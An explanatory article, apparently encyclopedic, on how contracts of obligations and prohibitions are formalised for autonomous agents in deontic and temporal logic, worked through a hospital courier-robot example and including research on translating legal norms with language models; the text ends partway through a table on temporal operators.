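# Contracts as obligations and prohibitions for autonomous agents, and the logical check of goals against them

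## What it means to bind an agent by a contract

In artificial intelligence, a contract is a set of rules stating what an autonomous agent must and must not do, and when. Researchers write the rules as logical formulae so that a program can reason about them together with the facts. Before acting, the agent can work out which outcomes would break a rule and choose its goals accordingly. The idea draws on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and on later work in electronic commerce, multi-agent systems and machine ethics.

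*Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (Bringsjord, Sundar G and colleagues, 2018) describes the state of affairs at a time t by a set of formulae, Γ(t). An agent's contract at that time is the part of Γ(t) that holds its obligations and prohibitions. The agent adopts a goal when it believes that failing to achieve the goal would breach the contract. "Tentacular" is the paper's word for an agent that recruits other agents over a network when it cannot reach a goal alone.

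### Agents, goals and norms

An agent, in the textbook sense, takes in information about its surroundings, computes something and acts on the result. Bringsjord and colleagues point out that even a program that computes factorials meets this definition. The agents that matter for contracts also have beliefs, goals and plans, in narrow technical senses of those words.

In logic, a belief is a formula that the agent treats as true. Unlike knowledge, it can be false, so a robot may believe that a corridor is empty when it is not. Saying that an agent believes or knows something does not imply that it has an inner life.

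A goal is a formula that the agent tries to make true. It can be simple, such as "the kitchen is clean", or more complex, such as "one agent believes that another agent believes every room is clean". A plan is a sequence of actions, each assigned to an agent and a time. The plan meets the goal if the goal follows logically from the known facts and those actions.

A norm is a rule stating what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted for an agent in a given situation. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines obeying a norm as acting as it prescribes in that situation, and violating it as acting contrary to it. A contract, then, is the set of norms that binds one agent at a given time. Each norm is a clause, and a breach occurs when a requirement of a clause in force is not met.

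Obligation, prohibition and permission can be defined in terms of one another. In *Deontic Logic* (1951), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright took permission as basic and defined the other two from it. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if leaving it undone is forbidden. "The robot must deliver the medicine" and "the robot must not fail to deliver the medicine" therefore express the same norm. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so a logic of contracts needs only one operator for both. Von Wright calls an act indifferent if doing it and leaving it undone are both permitted, as with smoking in a smoking compartment.

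He also stipulated that no act can be both obligatory and forbidden, because in ordinary usage we would reject calling an act both. People who draft contracts do not guarantee this, so an agent can easily end up with conflicting clauses.

### A few symbols

Here p and q stand for any two statements. The formula ¬p means "not p", p ∧ q means "p and q", and p → q means "if p then q". Logicians count p → q as false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false, whether or not q is true. Newcomers understandably find this odd, and it is one source of the paradoxes that arise when people write conditional duties in logic.

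The last symbol, ⊢, is read as "proves". Γ ⊢ p means that a reasoner can derive p from the formulae in Γ by fixed rules of inference. For example, if Γ contains "the robot takes the detour" and "the robot takes the detour → the trip lasts 25 minutes", then Γ ⊢ "the trip lasts 25 minutes". The arrow is part of a formula, whereas ⊢ relates a set of formulae to a formula that can be derived from it.

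Failing to prove p is not the same as proving ¬p. If nothing in Γ bears on whether a porter is in the corridor, a reasoner can derive neither "the porter is there" nor "the porter is not there". Each statement is consistent with Γ, meaning that adding it produces no contradiction. An agent that checks only whether a plan is consistent with its beliefs therefore applies a weaker test than one that requires proof that the plan is safe.

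### Why a norm is not a physical constraint

A robot with a flat battery cannot move. A robot with 19% charge can, and if its contract forbids it to go under 20%, it is in breach while it rolls along perfectly well. Bringsjord and colleagues write physical limits as an axiom:

¬can(a, α, t) → ¬happens(action(a, α), t)

Under this axiom, if agent a cannot perform action α at time t, then a does not perform α at t. The formalism has no matching axiom that leads from "a must not do α" to "a does not do α", and there should not be one. Von Wright had already made the general point that whatever is true is possible, but we cannot infer from someone's performing an act whether the act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

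A norm remains in force when an agent violates it, whereas an exception to a supposed law of nature shows that the law was wrong. If the robot enters a forbidden corridor at minute 15, its presence there is a breach because the prohibition is still in force at that time.

*Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) quotes a 1993 complaint by Meyer and Wieringa that specifications often just ruled out illegal behaviour, although it remained possible and someone had to decide what should happen next. A specification that treats punctual delivery as a fact about the robot cannot describe a late delivery or what the robot owes the nurse afterwards. Boella and colleagues accordingly call norms soft constraints, and note that a system with norms has to monitor behaviour and respond to violations.

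Engineers can turn a norm into a hard constraint, for instance by locking the corridor door during the forbidden period. Slavkovik and colleagues call such systems regimented and warn against overusing them, especially in digital environments, where locks are easy to add. They argue that constraints can cover every situation exactly only in small, controlled settings, and that disobeying is sometimes the responsible act. One of their examples is a robot guide dog that refuses the command to go forward because a car is running the red light. In *Electronic contracting in aircraft aftercare*, Meneguzzi, Miles and colleagues (2008) write that violations in commerce are also often unavoidable and sometimes even desirable.

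The drawback of this flexibility is that a norm by itself does not guarantee the agent's conduct, whereas a lock works whether or not the robot reasons well. Any assurance has to come from the agent's own reasoning or from somebody watching it.

### From deontic logic to machine ethics

Von Wright's 1951 paper launched deontic logic as an area of active research, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL*. The paper's operators applied to kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, and von Wright gave a mechanical truth-table test for deciding which formulae about such acts are true by logic alone. His system had no symbols for times or particular agents. He mentioned "x is permitted to do A" only as a possible extension of considerable complexity.

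Contracts entered this field through electronic trade. Kimbrough and Lee (1997), in *Formal Aspects of Electronic Commerce*, argued that commerce was missing fundamental improvements for lack of adequate formal theories, and they listed deontic reasoning among their subjects. Trade also requires a logic that represents the person to whom one owes a duty, which von Wright's logic left out. *A Logical Model of Directed Obligations and Permissions to Support Electronic Contracting* formalizes such duties, with the buyer's obligation to pay the seller as its example.

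By 2008 Meneguzzi and colleagues had a working prototype for aircraft engine contracts. Under the contracts they modelled, an airline pays an hourly rate for working engines, and the manufacturer must carry out scheduled maintenance within a time limit. A program called the observer receives copies of the messages between the two sides and sets a timer at each maintenance request. If no confirmation arrives in time, it alerts a second program, the manager, which prints a warning for a person to read. The manufacturer's program meets its obligations by running ready-made plans when requests come in. Programmers did most of the reasoning in advance by writing these plans, and the observer detects a breach only after it has happened.

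An agent's choice whether to follow norms was central to research on normative multi-agent systems. Boella and colleagues, who organised a symposium on the subject in 2005, require that agents be able to decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms. They do not specify how an agent works internally or how it makes that decision.

Researchers in machine ethics, the attempt to build moral principles into machines, used similar tools. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) automated versions of an old principle about when one may do something that has both good and harmful effects. They used the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic that combines a theory of events and time with operators for belief, knowledge, intention and obligation. The 2018 definition of an agent's contract uses the same calculus.

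### Two senses of "contract"

In law, a contract is an agreement by which the parties come to owe each other something. A robot does not agree to anything, and Bringsjord and colleagues concede this about the household agents in one of their scenarios. Strictly speaking, those agents have not entered into contracts, but they know that their human owners have, and they know the contents. The part of a legal contract that carries over is its form, with separate clauses, deadlines and provisions for what happens after a breach.

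Systems engineers use "contract" in a different sense, to mean a specification for one component of a larger system. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A is what the component may assume about its environment and G is what it must deliver if those assumptions hold. For example, a battery supplier might guarantee 24 volts if the room stays between 0 and 40 degrees. The firm that assembles the system can then calculate properties of the whole from the contracts of its components. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) is a monograph on the theory.

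A contract that pairs an assumption A with a guarantee G resembles a conditional duty ("if A, then G is owed"), but the resemblance can mislead. A component that fails to deliver G when A holds has not met its specification. The pair (A, G) does not distinguish what is permitted from what actually happens, and it contains no further duty that applies after a failure. A contract made of norms can make that distinction and can also include such a duty, which is needed when a courier is late.

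### The courier contract

A hospital robot has to take medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. At minute 0 it is standing in the pharmacy, next to its charger. Four clauses bind it:

1. Deliver the medicine by minute 30.
2. Do not be in corridor C from minute 10 until minute 20.
3. Never let the battery fall below 20%.
4. If the delivery is late, notify the nurse within 5 minutes.

The battery starts at 42%. It loses 1 percentage point per minute of travel and gains 2 per minute of charging. The robot can take either of two routes.

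| Route | Travel time | Battery used | Time in corridor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12 minutes | 12 points | From the 4th to the 8th minute after departure |
| Detour | 25 minutes | 25 points | None |

Clause 1 requires something to happen once. Clauses 2 and 3 require something to stay true, one for ten minutes and the other indefinitely. Clause 4 applies only if the robot has breached clause 1, so logicians would call it a contrary-to-duty obligation. Complying with clause 4 does not undo the earlier breach, so a robot that tells the nurse at minute 32, as clause 4 requires, and delivers at minute 33 has still breached clause 1.

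The contract constrains the robot's route, departure time and charging, although no clause mentions them. If the robot sets off on the detour at minute 0 without charging, it arrives at minute 25 with time to spare and avoids the corridor, but its battery ends at 42 − 25 = 17%, which breaches clause 3. The contract permits taking the detour and permits leaving without charging, but forbids doing both, a pattern von Wright noticed in 1951. In his terms, taking the detour commits the robot to charging first.

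Timing matters in the same way on the other route, through the corridor. A robot that leaves at minute 0 is out of the corridor by minute 8. If it leaves at minute 5, it is in the corridor from minute 9 to minute 13 and breaches clause 2.

A person can settle such cases with pencil and paper because they see at once which calculations to do. The robot has only its clauses, its figures and a set of beliefs, some of which may be false. It needs a way to work out, before acting, which goals the contract requires and which plans it allows.

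## Turning clauses into formulae

Before the courier robot can reason about its contract, somebody has to write the four clauses as formulae. Logicians have not agreed on a notation for this. The simplest one puts a symbol for "ought" in front of an ordinary statement. It works for clauses 1 to 3 but fails on clause 4, and logicians devised many of the alternatives to handle clauses like that.

### Standard deontic logic

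The usual starting point is standard deontic logic, a regularised version of the system that von Wright proposed in 1951. It adds one operator, O, to propositional logic. Unlike von Wright's operators, this one applies to a whole statement, so Op means "it is obligatory that p". A prohibition is O¬p and a permission is ¬O¬p. Besides the truths of propositional logic, the system has two axioms and two rules:

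- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is too, so is its second part.
- Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- From p and p → q, infer q.
- If p is a theorem, Op is a theorem.

The second axiom is von Wright's ban on conflicting obligations. The last rule makes every logical truth obligatory, so even a robot with no contract ought to "deliver the medicine or not deliver it". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians mostly accept this rule for convenience, because it keeps the system within a well-studied family of logics, and few have defended it on its merits.

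The standard interpretation uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might go. Op holds if p is true in every world counted as acceptable. The ban on conflicts amounts to assuming that at least one acceptable world exists. For the courier, the acceptable worlds are the runs in which it keeps clauses 1 to 3, and those clauses become three plain obligations. Clause 4 is harder because it concerns a late delivery, which never happens in an acceptable world.

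### Ross's paradox

The first problem arises from clause 1 alone. The formula p ∨ q means "p or q, or both". Since p → (p ∨ q) is a theorem, O(p → (p ∨ q)) is too, by the last rule. The first axiom then gives Op → O(p ∨ q). So if the robot ought to deliver the medicine, it ought to deliver the medicine or throw it away. This puzzle goes back to a 1941 paper by Alf Ross. In the usual example, someone who ought to post a letter ought to post it or burn it.

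The inference is harmless if the agent checks its whole contract. A robot that throws the medicine away satisfies the derived obligation to "deliver or throw away" but still breaches the original obligation to deliver. The inference is dangerous if the agent adopts derived obligations as goals one at a time, because it could pick this one and throw the medicine away, which is easier than delivering it.

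### Chisholm's puzzle

Roderick Chisholm's puzzle of 1963 does more damage. A man called Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and ought to tell them he is coming if he goes. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. The courier contract produces the same pattern once the hospital adds a rule against false alarms:

1. The robot ought to deliver on time.
2. It ought to be that if the robot delivers on time, it sends no lateness notice.
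3. If the robot does not deliver on time, it ought to send a notice.
4. The robot does not deliver on time.

These sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. A faithful encoding has to preserve both properties. Let d stand for "the robot delivers on time" and n for "the robot notifies the nurse". There are three natural ways to write the two conditionals, and all of them fail:

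| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(d → ¬n) | ¬d → On | Contradiction |
| O(d → ¬n) | O(¬d → n) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| d → O¬n | ¬d → On | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |

In the first row, sentences 1 and 2 imply O¬n by the first axiom, while sentences 3 and 4 imply On. The ban on conflicts makes these contradictory. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot reasoning from such a contract could derive any goal.

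The second row avoids the contradiction by making clause 4 redundant. Since d → (¬d → n) is a theorem, Od already implies O(¬d → n). By the same argument, Od implies "it ought to be that if the robot is late, it plays music". The third row fails because ¬d makes any conditional with d as its antecedent true.

Giving up the ban on conflicts does not help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that On and O¬n together still make everything obligatory in any logic of this family. A reasoner can weaken O¬n to O(¬n ∨ r), for any r, and combine that with On to get Or. Van der Torre and Tan (2003) block such derivations by splitting them into two phases. A reasoner may combine obligations in the first phase and weaken them in the second, but may not then combine the weakened ones.

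Clause 4 causes a problem even without the rule against false alarms. In the standard system, Od, ¬d → On and ¬d together imply O(d ∧ n), an obligation to deliver on time and also to report being late. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. The obligation is logically consistent, but no hospital would read the contract as requiring it.

### Why "if p, then obligatory q" misbehaves

Both ¬d → On and d → O¬n use the arrow of propositional logic, which makes a formula true whenever its first part is false. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, give this as the reason for not defining a conditional obligation that way. If the robot delivers on time, at minute 25, then "late → obligatory to notify the nurse" is true, but so is "late → obligatory to smash the vial", and so is the same formula with any other action.

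These duties never apply, since their condition is false, but they still matter to an agent that plans ahead. It has to work out what it would owe if things went wrong, and it can no longer tell from the formulae which clauses are real and which are accidental. Negating a clause also causes trouble. The negation of p → Oq is p ∧ ¬Oq, so a programmer who writes "it is false that a late robot must pay a fine" in this notation has also written that the robot is late.

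The arrow also makes exceptions impossible to state. If p → Oq is true, then (p ∧ r) → Oq is true for every r. An obligation to deliver whenever the pharmacy has an order therefore still applies when the ward is on fire.

### Conditional obligation and detachment

The usual remedy is a two-place operator, O(q | p), which means "given p, it is obligatory that q" and is not defined by the arrow. Clause 4 becomes O(n | ¬d). Many logicians treat a plain obligation Oq as O(q | ⊤), where ⊤ is always true.

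A conditional obligation is of little use until the agent can detach a plain one from it. There are two ways to do so:

- Factual detachment: from p and O(q | p), infer Oq.
- Deontic detachment: from Op and O(q | p), infer Oq.

Factual detachment and deontic detachment each look reasonable alone. Under factual detachment, the late robot must notify the nurse because it is late, but under deontic detachment it must not notify her, because it ought to be on time and a punctual robot sends no notice. Accepting both without restriction brings back Chisholm's paradox, so researchers tended to choose one.

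Factual detachment is more useful for an agent that has to act on its contract, because it starts from the agent's actual situation. Critics object that it lets wrongdoers create their own duties. In James Forrester's 1984 example, a man will kill his mother and is subject to the norm that if he kills her, he ought to do it gently. Factual detachment then gives him a duty to kill her gently. Likewise, a courier that has decided to dawdle would acquire a duty to send a notice, even though it could still hurry up instead.

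José Carmo and Andrew Jones answer this by allowing detachment only when the condition is settled. Facts that are fixed given the agents' own decisions yield "actual" obligations, and facts that would be fixed whatever the agents decided yield "ideal" ones. If a robot has decided to be late but could still be on time, it has an actual obligation to send a notice and an ideal obligation to deliver on time without one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the word "ought" does not seem to have these two meanings. It also asks which obligation should guide action, since nobody can satisfy both. Its own account has one kind of obligation, in force at different times, which suits the courier better because the contract already refers to many times.

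### Writing norms as rules

Input/output logic goes further and stops treating a norm as a formula that is true or false. A norm is a rule with an input and an output, and a reasoner feeds in facts and collects what comes out. Boella and van der Torre, in *Contracts in Multiagent Systems*, use one version of this machinery to work out the consequences of an agent's beliefs. Let E be a set of rules and S a set of facts:

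out₀(E, S) = S

outᵢ₊₁(E, S) = outᵢ(E, S) ∪ {l : L → l is in E and L ⊆ outᵢ(E, S)}

Each round adds the output l of every rule whose inputs L are already in the set, until nothing new appears (∪ joins two sets, and ⊆ means "is contained in"). The arrow is part of a rule and has no truth value. If "late" is not among the facts, the rule "late → notify" yields nothing, so a false condition cannot create duties.

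However, this version still produces a contradiction when applied directly to Chisholm's puzzle. The procedure starts with the fact ¬d and the rules "always → d", "d → ¬n" and "¬d → n". The first round adds d and n, and the second adds ¬n. The contradiction does less damage than before, because the procedure adds only the outputs of rules and never draws arbitrary conclusions from a contradiction. Still, the robot is instructed both to notify and not to notify. Constrained versions of input/output logic are meant for such cases. Engesser and Ciabattoni credit them with handling some conflicts and some contrary-to-duty obligations, but not norms about other norms.

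Defeasible deontic logic adds priorities between rules, which makes it a natural notation for exceptions. Its rules have the form

r: a₁, …, aₙ ⇒ c

where r is a label, the a's are premises and c is a conclusion, which may carry a mark for obligation, prohibition or permission. To prove a conclusion, a reasoner first finds a rule whose premises hold. It then looks at every rule for the opposite conclusion and has to show either that the opposing rule does not apply or that a stronger rule beats it. Take "r₁: order ⇒ obligatory to deliver" and "r₂: order, evacuation ⇒ obligatory not to deliver", with r₂ ranked above r₁. On an ordinary day r₂ does not apply and the robot must deliver. If somebody adds the fact that staff are evacuating the ward, r₂ applies, and the duty to deliver disappears. Ordinary proof, the ⊢ of propositional logic, cannot withdraw a conclusion when the facts grow.

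The logic also has compensatory obligations, which some contract languages arrange in a reparation chain such as "deliver on time ⊗ notify the nurse". The second duty applies if the agent breaches the first, a third can follow the second, and so on. This notation is a compact way to write penalty clauses, but it implies that performing the second duty makes up for the breach. That is reasonable for a late fee but doubtful for clause 4, because the patient still lacks the medicine after the agent notifies the nurse.

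### Obligations with atomic contents only

Engesser and Ciabattoni go in the other direction and cut the language down. In their logic, only an atomic statement or another norm can be obligatory or forbidden. The grammar is short, with ω for what a norm may require and φ for any formula:

φ ::= ω | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ

ω ::= p | Oω | Fω | **O**(ω|φ) | **F**(ω|φ)

Here p is an atomic statement and F means "forbidden". The bold operators are the conditional norms that a designer writes down, and the plain ones are the norms that apply in the actual situation. Two axioms connect them:

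**O**(ω|φ) ∧ φ → Oω

**F**(ω|φ) ∧ φ → Fω

The logic has factual detachment but not deontic detachment. The designer can make a clause's condition as complex as they like, but not its content, so "obligatory to deliver or throw away" is not a formula of the language and Ross's paradox cannot arise. The pragmatic oddity O(d ∧ n) cannot be written either, but this only partly solves the problem, since Od and On can still both hold for a late robot.

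The restriction has a precedent in the Indian philosophical school of Mīmāṃsā, which held that a command has a single goal. It also simplifies reasoning. The two authors prove that reasoning in this logic reduces to reasoning in ordinary propositional logic, for which efficient software exists. A conflict, in which **O**ω and **F**ω are both true, does not produce a contradiction. **O**(ω|φ) does not imply **O**(ω|φ ∧ ψ), so a designer's clause does not automatically generate further clauses with longer conditions.

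Because obligations are restricted to single atoms, they no longer follow from one another. A duty to deliver within 30 minutes does not imply a duty to deliver within an hour, even though anyone who meets the 30-minute limit also meets the one-hour limit. Prohibition needs its own symbol, because O¬p is not allowed. A hospital that wants the robot to "deliver the medicine or return it to the pharmacy" has to invent a single atom, say "medicine secured", and state separately when it is true. These limits matter little for the courier's clauses, which each require or forbid one thing.

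An extended version allows conditions about the agent's beliefs. Engesser and Ciabattoni's example is a self-driving car whose goal is to pull over to the right, where there may be a cyclist. "Forbidden to move right if the car believes a cyclist is there" is weaker than "forbidden to move right if the car cannot rule out a cyclist", because only the second stops a car that has no belief either way. A drafter working in English could easily write the first when they mean the second.

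### In force, kept and breached

The formula Od means that clause 1 is in force. The formula d means that the robot delivers on time. Neither implies the other, and the four combinations describe different situations:

| | Delivered on time (d) | Not delivered on time (¬d) |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 in force (Od) | Kept | Breached |
| Clause 1 not in force (¬Od) | Delivery that nobody required | No breach |

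If the contract only supports Od, a programmer who writes d into the background set has told the robot that the delivery will happen, so the robot has no reason to bring it about.

Engesser and Ciabattoni define a breach for each form of norm. A plain obligation is breached when Oω ∧ ¬ω holds, and a plain prohibition when Fω ∧ ω holds. A conditional obligation is breached when O(ω|φ) ∧ φ ∧ ¬ω holds, meaning that the norm exists, its condition is true, and what it requires is false. A robot that delivers on time and sends no notice does not breach clause 4, because that clause's condition is false.

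Other logicians give a breach its own symbol. In the 1950s Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently used such a symbol to define obligation in terms of necessity. In Anderson's version, s means roughly "somebody has violated some demand", and Op ("p is obligatory") is short for □(¬p → s), which means "necessarily, if p is false, there is a violation". A single s is too crude for contracts because it does not identify which clause was breached. A robot that learns only that a violation has occurred cannot tell whether it still has to message the nurse or charge the battery.

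Wyner (2006), in *A Functional Program for Agents, Actions, and Deontic Specifications*, uses more informative markers. His program, the Abstract Contract Calculator, simulates agents acting under obligations. When an agent fulfils or violates an obligation, the program adds a marker that records the agent, the action and the type of norm. Further duties can then depend on that marker, and Wyner argues that this dependence separates a contrary-to-duty obligation from a simple change of duties.

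In the courier example, suppose the nurse cancels the order at minute 20. No delivery takes place by minute 30, so ¬d is true. The formula O(n | ¬d) would then oblige the robot to apologise for a delivery that nobody wanted any more. If clause 4 instead depends on a breach of clause 1, cancelling the order does not trigger the obligation to apologise.

Wyner also asks which actions violate an obligation. If Bill must deliver pizzas for an hour, tying his shoelaces is not delivering pizzas, but it isn't a violation either. His program therefore computes a specific opposite for an action, such as remaining for leaving, and treats all other actions as neither fulfilling nor violating the obligation. For sequences of actions, an obligation to do A and then B is one norm that can be breached once, whereas an obligation to do A followed by an obligation to do B can be breached twice.

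### Obligations owed to somebody

The formulae so far don't show to whom the robot owes the delivery, which matters when someone wants to waive a duty or complain about a breach. Boella and van der Torre include both parties by writing an obligation as O with subscripts a and o, where a is the agent bound and o is the organisation that imposes the norm. They define this obligation by treating the organisation as an agent with its own wishes, following the motto "Your wish is my command".

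Under their definition, agent a is obliged to do x in situation Y, with sanction s, if six conditions hold. In situation Y the organisation wants x, and it wants to count a failure to do x as a violation by a. In general it prefers no violations. If it counts a violation, it wants to apply s, and otherwise it prefers not to. Finally, the agent dislikes s. The last condition implies that a hospital robot indifferent to sanctions has no obligations, which is strange, because one would rather say that it has obligations but poor reasons to keep them.

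Boella and van der Torre also stress that contracts create new obligations and can set out procedures for creating more. They describe a contract as a small normative system inside a larger one. In their example, a debtor who misses a payment deadline becomes obliged to pay double.

Research on multi-agent systems uses a related notion, the social commitment, which specifies a debtor, a creditor, a condition and what the debtor will bring about if the condition holds. The creditor can release the debtor, which is hard to express with O alone. In the courier contract, it is unclear whether the robot owes the notice in clause 4 to the nurse or to the hospital. If the nurse replies "don't bother telling me next time", whether clause 4 still binds depends on which of them is the creditor.

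### The four clauses in symbols

The notation of Engesser and Ciabattoni can express the courier contract. Let d mean that the robot delivers the medicine by minute 30, c that it is in corridor C at some point between minute 10 and minute 20, b that its battery falls below 20%, and n that it notifies the nurse within 5 minutes of a late delivery. For now, all the times are part of the atoms.

| Clause | Formula | Breach |
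|---|---|---|
| 1. Deliver by minute 30 | Od | Od ∧ ¬d |
| 2. Keep out of corridor C | Fc | Fc ∧ c |
| 3. Keep the battery at 20% or more | Fb | Fb ∧ b |
| 4. If late, notify the nurse | **O**(n \| Od ∧ ¬d) | **O**(n \| Od ∧ ¬d) ∧ Od ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬n |

The condition of clause 4 is the breach of clause 1, which the logic permits because a condition may contain norms. If the robot is late, Od and ¬d hold, and On follows by factual detachment. If the nurse cancels the order, Od no longer holds, and the robot has no obligation under either clause.

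The false-alarm rule can also be written this way, as **F**(n|d). A late robot cannot detach a prohibition from it, because d is false. All four sentences of Chisholm's puzzle are then consistent and independent, and the late robot has one clear instruction about the notice.

### How an encoding goes wrong

Formulae can be logically correct and still differ in meaning from the contract. Vague words are one cause. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, discuss a care robot that must open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, with a further exception if the user is "highly distressed". They replace yes-or-no conditions with degrees between 0 and 1. The user scores each garment and sets a threshold for being dressed, for instance 0.8. A user wearing one sock (0.12) and a hat (0.11) scores 0.23 and counts as undressed. The robot can then compute whether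 the user is dressed, but the dispute about what "dressed" means becomes a dispute about which scores and threshold to choose.

"Unless" is another source of error. Earlier formalisations translate it as "or", and Assadi and Inverardi argue that this leads to inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions. They rewrite the rule: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, do not open them; otherwise, open them. The new version is clearer about exceptions, but it omits the request to open the curtains, so taken literally it makes the robot open them whenever it finds a dressed user. It also omits the duty to explain a refusal. Assadi and Inverardi may well take both for granted, but a program needs them written into the rule.

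Some faults lie in the contract itself. None of the courier's four clauses requires it to deliver the medicine after minute 30. A robot that read the contract literally could miss the deadline, notify the nurse and return to its charger, and it would have committed only one breach, of clause 1. The contract also does not provide for a fire that leaves corridor C as the only way out. Somebody has to notice that these clauses are missing, because a more expressive logic cannot supply them.

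Chisholm's puzzle suggests a few checks that don't require a known correct translation. The formulae should be consistent, and no clause should follow from the others. A designer can also test the formulae on cases where the right result is known. A delivery at minute 25 with a full battery should produce no breach, a delivery at minute 33 with a notice at minute 32 should produce one, and a cancelled order should produce none.

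### Translating text with language models

Translating legal norms into logic by hand is slow. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) mention anecdotal reports that an experienced coder gets through four or five pages of legal text a day. They had language models turn the complaint-handling part of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code into defeasible rules, then compared these with rules written by experts.

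Their scoring method is a useful checklist. For each extract, evaluators asked whether the rules covered everything in the text. They then asked five questions about each rule, in order: was it well formed, was its meaning right, was its type of norm correct, was its condition appropriate, and did its atoms have sensible names? A rule that failed one question failed all the later ones, and an incomplete set of rules lost half its score. For example, an extract that produces two rules, one perfect and one that passes two of the five questions, scores (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7, or 0.35 if something is missing. In one incomplete set, the rules listed the circumstances in which a supplier may close a complaint but left out the prohibition on closing it otherwise.

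In every experiment, all the models' labels for obligation, prohibition and permission were correct, but the models were less accurate on whole rules. In the best-balanced run, a fine-tuned GPT-4o produced 45 rules, of which 41 matched an expert rule in their conclusion and 36 matched in their conditions too. The experts had written 52 rules, so the model's precision for full matches was 80% and its recall 69%. Some of the apparent errors were legitimate rules that the experts had omitted. Even so, an agent working from this translation would be missing a good part of its contract.

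The models had particular trouble with cross-references. One provision allows a supplier to close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models invented an atom for "complied with clause (c)" but did not use it when they translated clause (c), so nothing linked the two rules. The same mistake could happen with the courier contract. If a translator writes "delivered" in clause 1 and "late" in clause 4 without connecting them, clause 4 will never apply. When Horner and colleagues gave the models a list of earlier atom names, the models reused them more often, but frequently in the wrong places.

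Recognising the type of norm is the easier part, and it does not always need a language model. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a small language model, Mistral 7B, correctly identified the type of norm in 86.9% of 443 rules from institutional policies. A simple statistical classifier using word counts and six features for words that mark obligation or permission reached 90.3%. Neither figure measures whether the translation preserved the rules' conditions and exceptions.

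Reasoning with the translated norms is a separate skill from translating them. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o scored 40% on problems built on Ross's paradox with a plain prompt, and 100% when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the size of the jump suggests that its low score was due more to the prompt than to a fixed limit on its ability.

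Researchers already use newer models to translate clauses as part of larger experiments. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate contracts in plain English. Gemini 3.6 Flash then turns the contracts into structured constraints, from which a program calculates what each contract is worth to the parties. The translation covers several consequences of a breach, including ending the relationship, cutting the next payment and carrying a shortfall forward. A mistranslated clause would change the calculated value and therefore the assessment of how well a model had negotiated.

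Better models will probably close much of the gap between machine and expert translations, but they cannot resolve disagreements between experts about which translation is right. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders formalised the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. Working independently, the coders agreed on about 3% of the rules, even when evaluators counted rules with the same meaning as a match. After the coders settled on a common vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%.

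## Adding time, deadlines and the moment of breach

The formulae for the courier contract put the times inside atoms such as "the robot delivers the medicine by minute 30". These are enough to judge a run that has ended, but the robot cannot use them at minute 12 to work out how long it has left. *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines* (Dignum and Kuiper, 1997) describes an agent's agenda as a set of deontic temporal constraints, meaning things the agent should do before a deadline or as soon as possible. To use such an agenda, the robot needs formulae that state the times separately.

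### Four times in one clause

A clause can involve up to four times: when the norm is in force, when its condition holds, when the required act is due, and when a breach occurs. Clause 4 involves all four. It is in force from minute 0, but its condition, a breach of clause 1, cannot hold before minute 30. The robot then has until minute 35 to send the notice, and if it doesn't, it breaches clause 4 at minute 35.

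| Clause | Duty in force | Condition | When the robot must comply | When a breach becomes a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deliver | From minute 0 | None | At any one moment up to minute 30 | Minute 30, if there has been no delivery |
| 2. Keep out of corridor C | Minute 10 to minute 20 | None | Throughout | The first moment in the corridor during that period |
| 3. Keep the battery at 20% or more | From minute 0 | None | Throughout | The first moment below 20% |
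| 4. Notify the nurse | From minute 30, if the robot is late | Breach of clause 1 | At any one moment up to minute 35 | Minute 35, if there has been no notice |

Confusing these times causes errors. If a programmer brings clause 1 into force at minute 30 because the clause states that time, the robot has no duty at minute 5 and so no reason to leave. If the programmer makes the notice due at the moment its condition comes true, the robot is late as soon as it owes the notice.

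### Achievement and maintenance obligations

An achievement obligation is a duty to bring something about at least once, usually by a deadline. A maintenance obligation is a duty to keep something true throughout an interval. Clauses 1 and 4 impose achievement obligations, and clauses 2 and 3 impose maintenance obligations. Guido Governatori and colleagues use this distinction in temporal defeasible logic, which adds times to the rules and priorities of defeasible deontic logic.

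Temporal logic can express both kinds with three operators. Fp means p is true now or at some later moment, and Gp means p is true now and at every later moment. The formula p U q ("p until q") means q comes true at some moment and p is true at every moment before that. The atoms now have to describe single moments. Let h mean "the robot hands over the medicine", δ "the clock reads minute 30", w "the clock reads between minute 10 and minute 20", c "the robot is in corridor C" and b "the battery is below 20%".

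| Clause | Kept | Breached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬δ U h | ¬h U (δ ∧ ¬h) |
| 2 | G(w → ¬c) | F(w ∧ c) |
| 3 | G¬b | Fb |

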